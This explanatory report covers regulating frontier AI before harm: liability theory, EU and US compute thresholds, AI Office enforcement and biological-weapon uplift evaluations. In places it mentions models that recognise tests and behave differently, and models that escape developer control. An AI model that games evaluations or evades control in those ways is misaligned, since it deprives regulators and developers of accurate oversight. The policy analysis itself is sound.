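# Measuring and Regulating the Creation of Advanced AI Before It Causes Harm

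## The problem of regulating before harm

Frontier AI regulation consists of the laws, agency powers and voluntary agreements through which governments try to influence how companies build and use the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable at a given time. Such a model can write prose and software, answer scientific questions and, when given the right tools, operate a computer with little supervision.

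*Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that US state legislators introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150 of them. Many of these bills address harms already familiar from court cases and news reports, such as deepfakes and biased hiring software. Others aim to prevent catastrophes, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. These preventive laws work only if someone can identify dangerous systems before they cause harm and the government can act effectively on that information.

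### How a frontier model comes to exist

Building a frontier model takes several stages, which overlap in practice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a scientific review advised by nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations, describes these stages. Developers first collect and clean enormous quantities of text, images and other data. In pre-training, a neural network then processes the data, and an algorithm adjusts the network's weights (the strengths of its internal connections) when it makes mistakes. Pre-training runs for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. A model's training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train it.

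The result is a broad but unpolished base model. In post-training, developers refine it, for instance by rewarding answers that people prefer or that a computer can verify, and they alternate between refining and testing until they are satisfied. Next they add filters, tools and a user interface. Finally they deploy the system to customers or only to their own staff, and keep monitoring and updating it.

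An outsider has the best chance of noticing a frontier model during pre-training, because somebody must supply, house and power the chips. The chip supply chain is concentrated, so a government can also stop a project at this stage by cutting off the hardware. Curl and Rozenshtein warn that interventions this early are blunt, since regulators can learn very little from a chip about what the finished model will do. Monitoring pre-training is also becoming less informative. Bengio and colleagues found that recent gains in capability came more from post-training and extra computing at the time of use than from larger models alone. Through distillation, which trains a "student" model on a stronger model's outputs, some researchers have produced highly capable models with as few as 1,000 examples.

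Direct evidence of danger tends to appear later, in the developer's internal tests between rounds of post-training. Outside testers see a model at this point only if the developer invites them or the law requires it.

Another problem is internal deployment, a developer's use of a model inside the company before or without public release. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) predicts that the world's most advanced systems will be used first inside the companies that build them. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) explains why this use is so hard for outsiders to monitor. Staff may use "helpful-only" versions that comply with any request, and may let them change code or launch training runs. Outsiders can learn about a public product from user complaints, press coverage and rivals' analyses, but they learn about an internal one only if the company discloses information.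 An internal system can also change continuously, with no release date to prompt an inspection. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear plants, where US inspectors work on site, and drug trials, whose protocols companies must submit before testing begins.

What happens inside AI companies matters to everyone else because the companies use their AI systems to build the next ones. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that the company's model Claude plays a very active role in designing its successor. Researchers use the term "recursive self-improvement" for AI systems doing the research that produces their more capable successors.

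Releasing a model publicly lets many more people observe it but removes some options for controlling it. A company can still withdraw a model that it runs on its own computers, but once it has published the weights for anyone to download, nobody can recall the copies.

### Rules beforehand or liability afterwards

A government can make a risky activity safer with rules that apply in advance, or it can let people act and make them pay for any harm. The economist Steven Shavell worked out when each does better. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, supposes that a company spends an amount x on care, that an accident has probability p(x), which falls as x rises, and that an accident does harm h. The best level of care for society is the one that minimises

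x + p(x) · h.

Liability alone leads the company to a different sum. It can lose no more than its assets, y, and victims will sue only with some probability, q. It therefore minimises

x + p(x) · q · min(h, y),

where min(h, y) is the smaller of the harm and the assets. To take illustrative numbers, a developer with assets of $10 billion, whose model could do $100 billion of harm and whose victims would sue half the time, weighs that accident at only $5 billion. It will spend too little on care. A regulator can order more, but it cannot observe each company's particular risk, so in Shavell's model it sets one standard for everybody, pitched at the average danger. Safer companies then spend too much and more dangerous ones too little. The choice turns on who knows the risk, whether the injurer can pay, and whether victims will sue.

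Developers know their own models far better than any agency does, which seems to favour liability. Bengio and colleagues note how little policymakers know about how companies build, test and protect these models. But developers can miss a dangerous capability before release, because models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use. Shavell also extends his model to a case in which the regulator knows something about the danger that companies do not. If companies underestimate the danger, a standard can correct the error. An intelligence service that knows which groups are seeking a pathogen may have such knowledge.

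Liability is a weaker deterrent when the injurer cannot pay for the harm. Economists call such an injurer judgment-proof, and Shavell (2008), in *Liability for Accidents*, concludes that it takes too few precautions and engages in too much risky activity. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) applies the point to start-ups that sell automated legal help, where a systematic error could hurt thousands of clients and the firm's assets might not cover even a fraction of the damage. The largest developers can pay much more, but Noema's *Your AI Breaks It?* points out that if a system killed a million people, damages would bankrupt its maker, who would then have no financial reason to care about still greater harm. The essay proposes punitive damages, which can exceed the loss in the case before the court. This helps only if a smaller accident leads to a court case before a catastrophe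 happens.

Insurance could stretch a company's means, and insurers could demand safety measures in return. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) doubt that they will, in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*. Cyber insurers tried something similar for two decades, with scant data on incidents and with questionnaires that missed the technical detail, and did little to reduce their clients' exposure. Many insurers now want to avoid AI altogether. US state commissioners had approved more than 80 per cent of requests to exclude AI damage from corporate policies by April 2026, according to a press report cited in CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026). (CSIS, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, is a Washington think tank.)

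Victims may also never sue. Schwarcz and Wolff observe that if an attacker uses a model to find a software flaw and write the malware, the victim may not learn that AI was involved. Lawfare's *The Developing Law of AI Regulation* adds that AI harms often occur at scale, or consist of a risk that has not yet materialised, and that traditional liability law struggles with both.

Liability keeps one clear advantage. Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, lists administrative cost as a further consideration. Courts start spending only when harm occurs, whereas an inspectorate costs money every year. (Lawsuits are not cheap once they begin: Shavell's later article cites estimates of a dollar or more in costs for every dollar that reaches a victim.)

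Whether liability or regulation works better depends on the harm. When a self-driving car hits someone, the victim knows whom to sue and the defendant can probably pay. When a model helps a stranger release a pathogen, the victims may know neither the model nor its maker, and no company could pay for the worst case. Shavell generally advises combining the two. If companies fear lawsuits somewhat, the regulator can set a lower standard and rely on liability to make the more dangerous companies exceed it. If that fear is weak enough, liability adds nothing. A writer for the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) who wants liability at the centre of AI governance concedes that it is a poor way to get safety research done, since the findings benefit people who did not pay for them.

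### The Collingridge dilemma and Scherer's problems

A regulator that decides to act before harm occurs must still choose when. David Collingridge described this difficulty, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily but cannot foresee its effects. Later the effects are plain, but so many people depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Bengio and colleagues describe a similar "evidence dilemma" for AI, made worse because capabilities grow quickly while evidence about their risks accumulates slowly.

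A government can partly ease the dilemma. It can get information earlier by paying for tests or compelling disclosure, and it can keep control for longer by, for example, having companies release a model in steps.

Regulating AI before it causes harm also requires a regulator to identify what counts as AI. Scherer (2015), a lawyer, questioned whether this is possible in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems*. Defining AI as thinking or acting like a human would exclude a chess program that plays in an inhuman way, while defining it as acting towards a goal would include a simple stamping machine. Scherer settles for a circular definition, under which a system is AI if its task would require intelligence in a human. *Is effective regulation of AI possible*, a commentary by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies on Scherer's article, treats the problem as less serious. It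 argues that lawmakers already regulate "energy" and "medicine" without exact definitions, and that they can leave an agency to work out which systems deserve scrutiny.

Scherer argues that AI development is hard to see because a small team can work online with ordinary equipment, and its members may live in several countries with different laws. They may combine ready-made components without anyone understanding the combined effect until afterwards. Even someone who examines the finished system may not understand how it works. After release, it may do things that nobody could reasonably foresee, which weakens a negligence claim. Scherer's example is C-Path, a program that surprised cancer researchers by finding that the tissue around a tumour was a better indicator of its course than the cancer cells were. The people legally responsible for a system may also lose control of it, or nobody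 may be able to control it at all.

Frontier AI development has been less hidden than feared. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of US dollars, and Scherer expected that large corporations and governments, which regulators can find, would probably do most of the work. The worry about opacity has held up better, because regulators know where the big developers are but still cannot see what their models can do. Distillation may also make small, hidden projects possible again.

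### What a regulator can measure, and what it can do

Because no instrument measures danger directly, a regulator picks a proxy, a quantity that stands in for the risk and is easier to observe. The regulator often also picks a threshold, the level of that quantity at which a legal or voluntary duty begins. Regulators can measure six broad things.

| Object | What it covers | When it becomes visible | Main weakness |
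|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Training compute, chips, spending | Before or during training | Size is a rough guide to danger |
| Capabilities | What a model can do when someone tries hard to get it to | During training and testing | A half-hearted tester will underestimate them |
| Propensities | What a model tends to do unprompted, such as deceiving or exceeding its instructions | During testing and use | A model may behave differently when it recognises a test |
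| Safeguards | Measures that stop misuse of a capability, such as a filter or an access limit | Before deployment | Attackers look for ways round them |
| The developer's conduct | Whether a company plans for danger and keeps to its plan | At any stage | A company can follow a bad plan faithfully |
| Incidents | Accidents, misuse and near misses | After something has gone wrong | The evidence may come too late |

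Evaluations are the usual tool for measuring a model's capabilities (what it can do), propensities (what it tends to do) and safeguards (what others can prevent it from doing). They are structured tests, and some measure uplift, meaning how much better people perform a harmful task with a model than without it. The main document on a developer's conduct is its safety framework, a published plan for testing its models and responding to dangerous results. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. A critical safety incident is an event that a law requires a developer to report, such as loss of control of a model.

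The measuring may be done by the developer, by an independent verification organisation (a private body that a government licenses to assess AI developers), or by a public body such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department's AI testing body. By June 2026 CAISI had agreements to evaluate models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*.

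A regulator's mildest power is to require a company to disclose what it knows. In an audit, someone checks what the company has disclosed. Licensing forbids an activity until a regulator approves it. An emergency block stops a model that is already in use or about to be released. A limit on growth would restrict how fast developers increase capability or computing power, whatever the test results of any single model. Measurement errors matter more as the power gets stronger, because blocking a harmless model by mistake prevents people from using it, while requiring disclosure by mistake only creates some paperwork.

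Suppose, for illustration, that developers produce 1,000 models, of which 50 are dangerous. A test catches 90 per cent of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the harmless ones. It therefore flags 45 dangerous models and 95 harmless ones, and misses 5 dangerous ones. Only about 32 per cent of the 140 flagged models are dangerous.

A rule that blocks every flagged model would stop roughly two harmless models for each dangerous one. Ignoring any good the dangerous models might have done, the rule is still worthwhile if the average dangerous model would do more than about 2.1 times (95 divided by 45) as much harm as blocking a harmless one does. A model that would help kill thousands of people would easily exceed that threshold, but one that would help with petty fraud may not.

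The harm done by wrongly blocking a model also depends on how long the block lasts. Suppose a flag led only to a short hold and a second test, which was equally accurate and whose errors were independent of the first test's. On average, 40.5 dangerous models and 9.5 harmless ones would fail both tests, so about 81 per cent of the models that stayed blocked would be dangerous. But the number of dangerous models that got through would rise from 5 to 9.5.

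Real regulators do not know these rates. Developers release few frontier models in a year, so regulators have few cases to check a test against. If only 5 in 1,000 models were dangerous, fewer than in the example, the same test would flag about 104 of them, of which four or five would be dangerous. And if some dangerous models recognise the test and behave well until it is over, the test will catch fewer than 90 per cent of them.

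### The case against regulating in advance

Critics of advance regulation can point to those 95 harmless models. Each might have helped with research, medicine or ordinary work, and the people who go without will never know what they missed. Blocking the 45 dangerous models also means losing benefits, because the same capability often has good and bad uses. Curl and Rozenshtein give the example of detailed knowledge of virology, which could speed up the development of a vaccine as well as a weapon. Developers also have to pay for compliance, and typically pass the cost on to their customers.

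Advance rules may end up protecting the companies they target. A large developer can afford lawyers and testing staff. A start-up with the same obligations may give up, and the survivors gain political weight. Curl and Rozenshtein cite the legal scholar Tim Wu's argument that highly concentrated industries develop outsized lobbying power and capture their regulators. Suspicious readers will notice that OpenAI openly advocated licensing for powerful models in 2023, as CSIS recalls. (This proves little by itself, since a company that was sincerely afraid of its own product would have asked for the same thing.)

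Foreign competition is the objection that has carried most weight in Washington. If American developers must wait for approval and Chinese developers need not, a company outside the regulator's reach may build the dangerous capability anyway, and the United States will have given up its lead for nothing. The Trump administration has made winning the AI race, particularly against China, its priority, and it wants a federal law to override state laws on the same matter, which is called preemption. The competition argument is stronger for misuse than for accidents. Slowing an American model does not stop an attacker from using a Chinese one, but it does prevent the accidents that the American model would have caused.

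Lawmakers who regulate before harm occurs may also not know what to regulate. A rule based on the size of training runs, written when size drove most of the progress, will miss gains that now come from post-training, and rules are hard to repeal once agencies and companies have organised themselves around them. Waiting for harm lets a society see what goes wrong and regulate that. Curl and Rozenshtein accept this but say it does little for the people who suffer in the meantime, and they think prevention is worth more when a harm is irreversible or happens too fast for any remedy. Rules also do not always hold back innovation. Schwartzstein and Shleifer argue that when an invention benefits society more than its inventor, safety standards can raise welfare by reducing the risk of litigation, provided that companies that comply face smaller damages or none.

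Some sceptics would rather strengthen the potential victims by patching software faster, ventilating buildings better and developing vaccines sooner. Curl and Rozenshtein recommend this approach wherever possible. They give nuclear weapons as an exception, because there is no good defence against them and governments can only try to deter their use or keep them from spreading. Much of the disagreement about frontier models is over which of their dangers can be defended against in this way.

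## The European Union's training-compute threshold

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, covers many kinds of AI system, and its chapter on general-purpose models uses an input, training compute, to help identify which models face the heaviest duties. Article 51 presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, or ten million billion billion operations. The Act defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and a model that has them belongs to the class of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". A systemic risk is one that is specific to high-impact capabilities and could spread widely, because many people use the model or because it could damage public health, safety, security or fundamental rights.

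A lower threshold, 10^23 FLOP, is used to help decide whether a model is general-purpose. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) apply it to models that generate language, or that make images or video from text, and allow exceptions above and below it. For example, a model that can only transcribe speech does not count as general-purpose even if its training took 10^24 FLOP.

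### Counting the operations

A developer can estimate training compute from two numbers that it knows in advance. Training data reach the network as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, each parameter (an adjustable weight) takes part in about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, while the network makes its prediction. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more. The total is therefore roughly

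C = 6ND,

where C is the training compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Llama 3.1 405B, whose weights Meta published in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

This figure is nearly four times the EU threshold but well below the 10^26 that American rules have used. Austria's telecoms regulator arrived at the same figure, according to the German magazine article *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*.

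The other method starts from the hardware, which Meta's model card lists as 30.84 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips. An H100 can perform at most about 989 trillion of the relevant operations per second. If Meta's chips achieved 40 per cent of that, the total was about 4.4 × 10^25 operations. The two estimates differ by about 16 per cent. The Commission accepts a 30 per cent margin of error, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*.

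Most disputes about the count will concern which computation to include. Under Recital 111 of the Act, the count includes all computation meant to improve the model before deployment, such as pre-training, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data.

### Entering and leaving the category

A developer has to reserve chips long before it uses them, so the Commission expects it to estimate total training compute before the main pre-training run. If the estimate is above 10^25, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, giving the figure and the method behind it. If the estimate is lower, the developer must keep counting, because later training could raise the total above the threshold.

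A notification this early contains little information about a model's dangers. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research service, therefore suggests a first notice when the developer commits its chips to training, a fuller one after training, and another when the model is final.

Article 52 allows the provider to contest the presumption by arguing, along with its notification, that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk. The provider must supply the evidence, such as actual or forecast benchmark scores, and its duties continue while the Commission considers the case. It cannot rely on its safeguards to make this argument because, in the Commission's view, a model that needs safeguards still poses the risk, and the safeguards are part of managing it.

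A better argument is that the model is no longer near the frontier. The threshold is a fixed number, but the capability it stands for is relative to the most advanced models, and the Commission expects the required level to rise as models improve. A provider could therefore take a model out of the category because competitors had overtaken it, even though the model was as dangerous as before.

The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. The criteria include the quality of the training data, the number of users, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months, but must give new reasons. Designation allows the Act to cover small but dangerous models, but only if someone notices them.

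### What providers must then do

Every provider of a general-purpose model must document how it built the model, inform companies that build products on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Some open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the provider of a model with systemic risk must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect the model and its physical infrastructure from theft, and test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave. Open-source models are not exempt from these additional duties. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

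The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, explains how companies can meet these broad duties. Its chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last only for models with systemic risk. A company that signs the safety and security chapter agrees to write a safety framework and decide in advance how much risk it would accept. It must examine at least four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Before releasing a model, it must send a report on it to the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these models, and in most cases it must bring in outside evaluators. A company that does not sign must show that it meets the Act's requirements by other adequate means.

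*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the code. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

Thousands of companies adapt models that others have trained, and the Commission did not want to treat each of them as a frontier developer. Under its guidelines, a company that modifies a model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third as much compute as training the original model. Such a provider has to document only its own changes, unless the result is a model with systemic risk. If the company cannot find out how much compute the original model took, the cutoff is instead a third of the relevant compute threshold, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*.

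A third of Llama 3.1 405B's training compute is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. A company could therefore modify the model using more than 10^25 FLOP, the threshold that puts a new model in the systemic-risk category, and still not become a provider by this criterion.

### The AI Office since August 2026

The duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. In the meantime, the EU amended the Act, postponing the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, to December 2027 and August 2028. The amendments did not change the duties for general-purpose models, as Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* explains, and the consolidated text of July 2026 still sets the threshold at 10^25. Models on the market before August 2025, including Llama 3.1, have until August 2027 to comply.

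Enforcement began on schedule on 2 August 2026. The AI Office can now demand documents, evaluate models itself, order corrections and impose fines. It opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, and gained a scientific panel of 60 independent experts and a lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of Oxford, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as 29 August. One set of requests covered security, independent evaluations and the monitoring of models after release, and its recipients included developers of some of the world's most advanced models. Another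 went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. If the answers are insufficient, the Office can evaluate a model itself, and the Commission has drafted procedural rules for such evaluations.

On 11 September, after incidents involving OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall publicly in connection with particular incidents.

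The Office may struggle to use these powers. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030 (Lawfare, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). The EU also faces political pressure. Soares recounts that after it announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, President Trump accused it of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would face consequences.

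### The American figure

The United States had already set a threshold ten times higher. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that gives the president powers over industry. Companies had to tell the government about any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including how they protected its weights and how it performed in safety tests, but the order did not limit what they could build. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23 operations.

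It also covered computing clusters with fast internal networks that could perform more than 10^20 operations per second. At full speed, such a cluster could complete 10^26 operations in under twelve days, so the government would hear about machines able to train a model past the threshold as well as models that had already passed it.

The Commerce Department proposed detailed reporting rules in September 2024, but had not completed them when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) nevertheless credits the order with showing that compute-based reporting is administratively workable, although nobody tested whether reports would be accurate if a company was determined to hide something. The 10^26 figure is still used in SB 53, California's law on published safety plans.

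### The case for counting compute

Heim and Koessler (2024) gave the fullest early defence of such thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim is also an author of the later study with the same title). They treat compute as an initial filter. Crossing the threshold should prompt a regulator to examine a model more closely, and that examination should determine what the developer has to do. On this view, flagging a harmless model by mistake does little damage, since the public can still use it.

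Compute is useful as a filter because developers know it before training ends, while test results come later. It is a single number that people outside the company can check, at least in principle, without learning how the model works. It also tends to rise with capability. Erben and colleagues cite data on 231 language models in which those trained with more compute tended to predict text better. No other measure available to regulators this early predicts capability as well.

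Erben and colleagues find that training compute predicts average performance over many tasks much better than performance on any single task. A government worried about biological weapons cares about a few specific skills, so it can use the compute figure to choose which models to test, but it still needs to test them.

A high threshold also spares small developers. Compute costs money, so a university group or a start-up will usually stay below the line and can tell that it has without legal advice. But the threshold protects them less than it once did. An H100 running at 40 per cent of peak speed needs about 7 million hours to perform 10^25 operations. At an illustrative rent of $2 an hour, that costs $14 million, which a well-funded start-up can afford. Crossing 10^26 would cost about $140 million.

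### Better algorithms and smaller models

Sara Hooker, who then led the research arm of the AI company Cohere, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, so a fixed threshold will probably fail to reduce risk. She pointed to small recent models that outperform much larger older ones. For instance, Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 did better than the 180-billion-parameter Falcon, which Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute had released less than a year before.

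A more worrying example is V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024. V3 uses only 37 billion of its parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the formula gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the EU threshold. DeepSeek then turned V3 into R1, which rivalled OpenAI's best public reasoning model of the time. Erben and colleagues estimate that post-training made up roughly 20 per cent of R1's total compute. Even with that included, R1's total is less than half the threshold.

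R1 also shows a gap in the rule for modifiers. If post-training took 20 per cent of R1's total training compute, it took about a quarter of the compute used to train the base model. A different company that did the same post-training on DeepSeek's base model would have stayed below the one-third threshold and would not have become a provider, even though its modification would have produced one of the most capable models in the world.

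Distillation takes even less compute. If a teacher model with 405 billion parameters writes 1,000 worked examples of 10,000 tokens each, at two operations per parameter per token, it uses about 8 × 10^18 FLOP, less than a millionth of the EU threshold. Recital 111 counts those operations as synthetic data generation, but its wording does not cover the far larger number used to train the teacher.

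Defenders of the threshold can reply that a distilled model usually comes after the model it learned from. If regulators examined the earlier model properly, they already have some idea of what the distilled one might do. They are then less likely to be surprised by it, but they still may not be able to control it, since it may belong to a company that has no duty to add safeguards.

### Computation after training

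A model can also gain capability from computation done while it is in use, by reasoning for longer, trying a problem many times and keeping the best answer, or working through software that gives it tools and a memory. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) argues that these methods have broken the link between training compute and capability at the frontier. It suggests that a capability that would need 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers at once might need only 10^24 in a model that uses more computation when answering. None of the threshold rules it surveys imposes any duty on this later computation.

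Somebody has to pay for the extra computation each time, which limits how many people can use such a capability but does little to limit an attacker who needs only one good answer.

Ansari assesses twenty ways to govern computation when a model is used and finds that companies already run the technology behind fifteen of them. The mechanisms work against customers of a cooperative cloud company, but he judges none adequate against a state that runs the model itself, and people who download weights can remove the safeguards built into them. Checking individual queries also intrudes on users' privacy far more than counting the operations in a training run does. Like most critics, Ansari would keep the thresholds as a first filter and add other rules.

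### A fixed number in a growing field

Erben and colleagues report that the compute used to train notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024. If that continues, the training run at any given rank by size will be ten times larger in about a year and a half. The 10^25 threshold covered a few leading models when legislators agreed on it in 2023, but now covers many that are far from the frontier. Erben and colleagues recommend raising it to 10^26, reviewing it twice a year and aiming to cover the 10 to 20 most advanced models, so that a small regulator can study each one properly.

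Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold instead. Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. If that rate has held since the Act entered into force in August 2024, a capability that then took 10^25 FLOP takes about 9 × 10^23 today. To keep covering models with that capability, the Commission would have to cut the threshold to less than a tenth of its present level, and would then have far more models to examine.

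Article 51 obliges the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, but the right adjustment depends on what the threshold is for. If the Commission wants early warning of new capabilities, it should raise the threshold as the largest training runs grow. To supervise every model with a particular dangerous capability, it would need to lower the threshold over time or, more sensibly, test for that capability. A compute threshold is better suited to early warning, because developers can count operations before they know what a model can do. However, raising the threshold would leave more small models to the designation procedure, which depends on the AI Office's few evaluators.

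### Checking the count

The EU currently depends on the compute figures that developers report. Ansari observes in his hardware paper that neither the EU's regime nor the American one had an independent technical means of checking them. Erben and colleagues propose that each developer report two estimates of training compute, one from the hardware and one from the number of parameters, as in the Llama example above. A large gap between the two would prompt questions, as would a model that performed suspiciously well for its declared compute. But a model might also perform well because its developer had found a better algorithm, so unexpectedly strong performance could justify only an inquiry.

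Finding an undeclared training run is harder. Cloud companies already record how many chips each customer uses and for how long, for billing. In cooperative settings, software has identified AI training from power use and network traffic with 95 per cent accuracy, but Ansari found no systematic tests against customers who disguise their work. The records also do not cover a developer that owns its data centres, as some of the largest do, or one that splits a run between several providers. Erben and colleagues add that the Act does not clearly entitle the AI Office to cloud companies' data.

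Counting operations on the chip itself could close some of these gaps. Nvidia's H100 already contains counters, but they are meant for debugging, and an owner could probably tamper with them. Ansari cites an estimate that secure versions would take between 18 months and four years to develop and about four more years to spread widely enough. For now, whistleblowers may be the AI Office's best source on hidden runs, since many employees have to know about a large training run.

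### Regulating the company instead

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, proposes a different trigger, which would apply the rules to companies rather than individual models. A company would come under supervision once its annual spending on AI research and development, or a similar measure of its size, passed a certain level. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who later worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, and Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, wrote the paper.

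Such a trigger avoids several of the problems above. It would still cover a developer that moves its budget from pre-training to reasoning, or from one large model to several small ones, because the developer still spends the money. The rules would also cover activities that aren't tied to a single model, such as how a company guards its weights, which systems its staff use internally and whether managers listen to warnings. Financial regulators already supervise large banks as institutions, as well as approving particular products. A small company that trained one large model would not face the obligations meant for large developers.

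Spending is an even more indirect proxy for danger than compute. A company may spend billions on recommendation software or self-driving cars and never build a frontier model. DeepSeek put the cost of renting chips for V3's training at under $6 million. Its whole research budget was certainly much larger, but a threshold set to cover only the largest American companies might still have missed DeepSeek. Accountants would have to decide which salaries and failed experiments count as AI research, and a company could spread the spending among subsidiaries or partners. Foreign and state-backed laboratories may not publish accounts. A dollar threshold would also become outdated as chips get cheaper, so lawmakers would have to revise it, as they would a threshold in FLOP.

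Under a spending trigger, a regulator would have little reason to look at a small company with one dangerous model, while a compute trigger can miss a large company whose risks come from post-training or internal use. Lawmakers can combine the two. SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for developers that both pass 10^26 operations and have large revenues, and the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US Congress, sorts developers into tiers by spending. Requiring both conditions keeps the number of regulated companies small but exempts any developer that falls below either threshold. If meeting one condition were enough, the law would cover more of the dangerous developers, but also more of the harmless ones.

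## Testing whether a model helps people make biological weapons

The most developed tests that a compute threshold can trigger assess whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon. By July 2025, every safety framework published by a frontier developer mentioned biological risk, according to Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025). The company says this risk gets attention because a virus can spread far beyond where it is released, and because the equipment and materials that amateurs once lacked have become cheaper and easier to get.

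Nobody can run the decisive experiment, which would be to give a model to people who want to build a weapon and count how many succeed. Researchers use substitutes, from written questions to laboratory work with harmless materials. Substitutes that more closely resemble the real activity take longer and cost more.

### Written tests

The cheapest tests check what a model knows. Anthropic describes several in the system card for Claude Opus 4, the safety document it published with the model in May 2025. For one test, biosecurity staff at the consultancy Deloitte wrote 33 questions about biological weapons. Anthropic set its threshold for concern at matching or beating people with relevant PhDs on 27 of them. Opus 4 beat them on 17, one fewer than an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7. Experts graded the answers by hand, and Anthropic considered the scores unreliable.

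Someone making a virus would also need to work out why an experiment had failed. The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, covers this troubleshooting. Its questions combine text and images, and a model scores on a question only if it picks every true statement and no false ones. Expert virologists averaged 22.1 per cent on questions in their own specialities. Sonnet 3.7 had exceeded that average before Opus 4 appeared. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, reports a score of 58 per cent.

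In longer tests, a model with software tools works through the design of a whole process for obtaining a virus. Opus 4's best of five attempts scored 0.83 on one such task, and Anthropic treated scores above 0.80 as evidence of danger. Opus 4 scored 0.72 on another task. Mythos 5.1 exceeded 0.80 on both.

### The planning trial and the ASL-3 decision

A model that answers questions well may still not help a beginner much if they don't know what to ask. An uplift trial measures the benefit more directly by comparing people with and without the model. Anthropic gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only the internet, while the others also had a version of Claude without safeguards. Deloitte graded the plans. The average score was 25 per cent for the control group, 63 per cent for the group with Claude Opus 4, and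 42 per cent for a group with the less capable Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic put Opus 4's uplift, the ratio of its group's score to the control group's, at 2.53.

Anthropic had decided that a ratio of 2.8 or less would keep risk acceptable and that 5 or more would add significant risk. Opus 4 was below the lower line, but each average came with a margin of plus or minus 13 percentage points. If both averages were wrong by that much in opposite directions, the true ratio could be as low as 1.3 or as high as 6.3. (The trial could hardly have produced a ratio of 5 in any case. With the control group at 25 per cent, perfect plans would have given a ratio of 4.)

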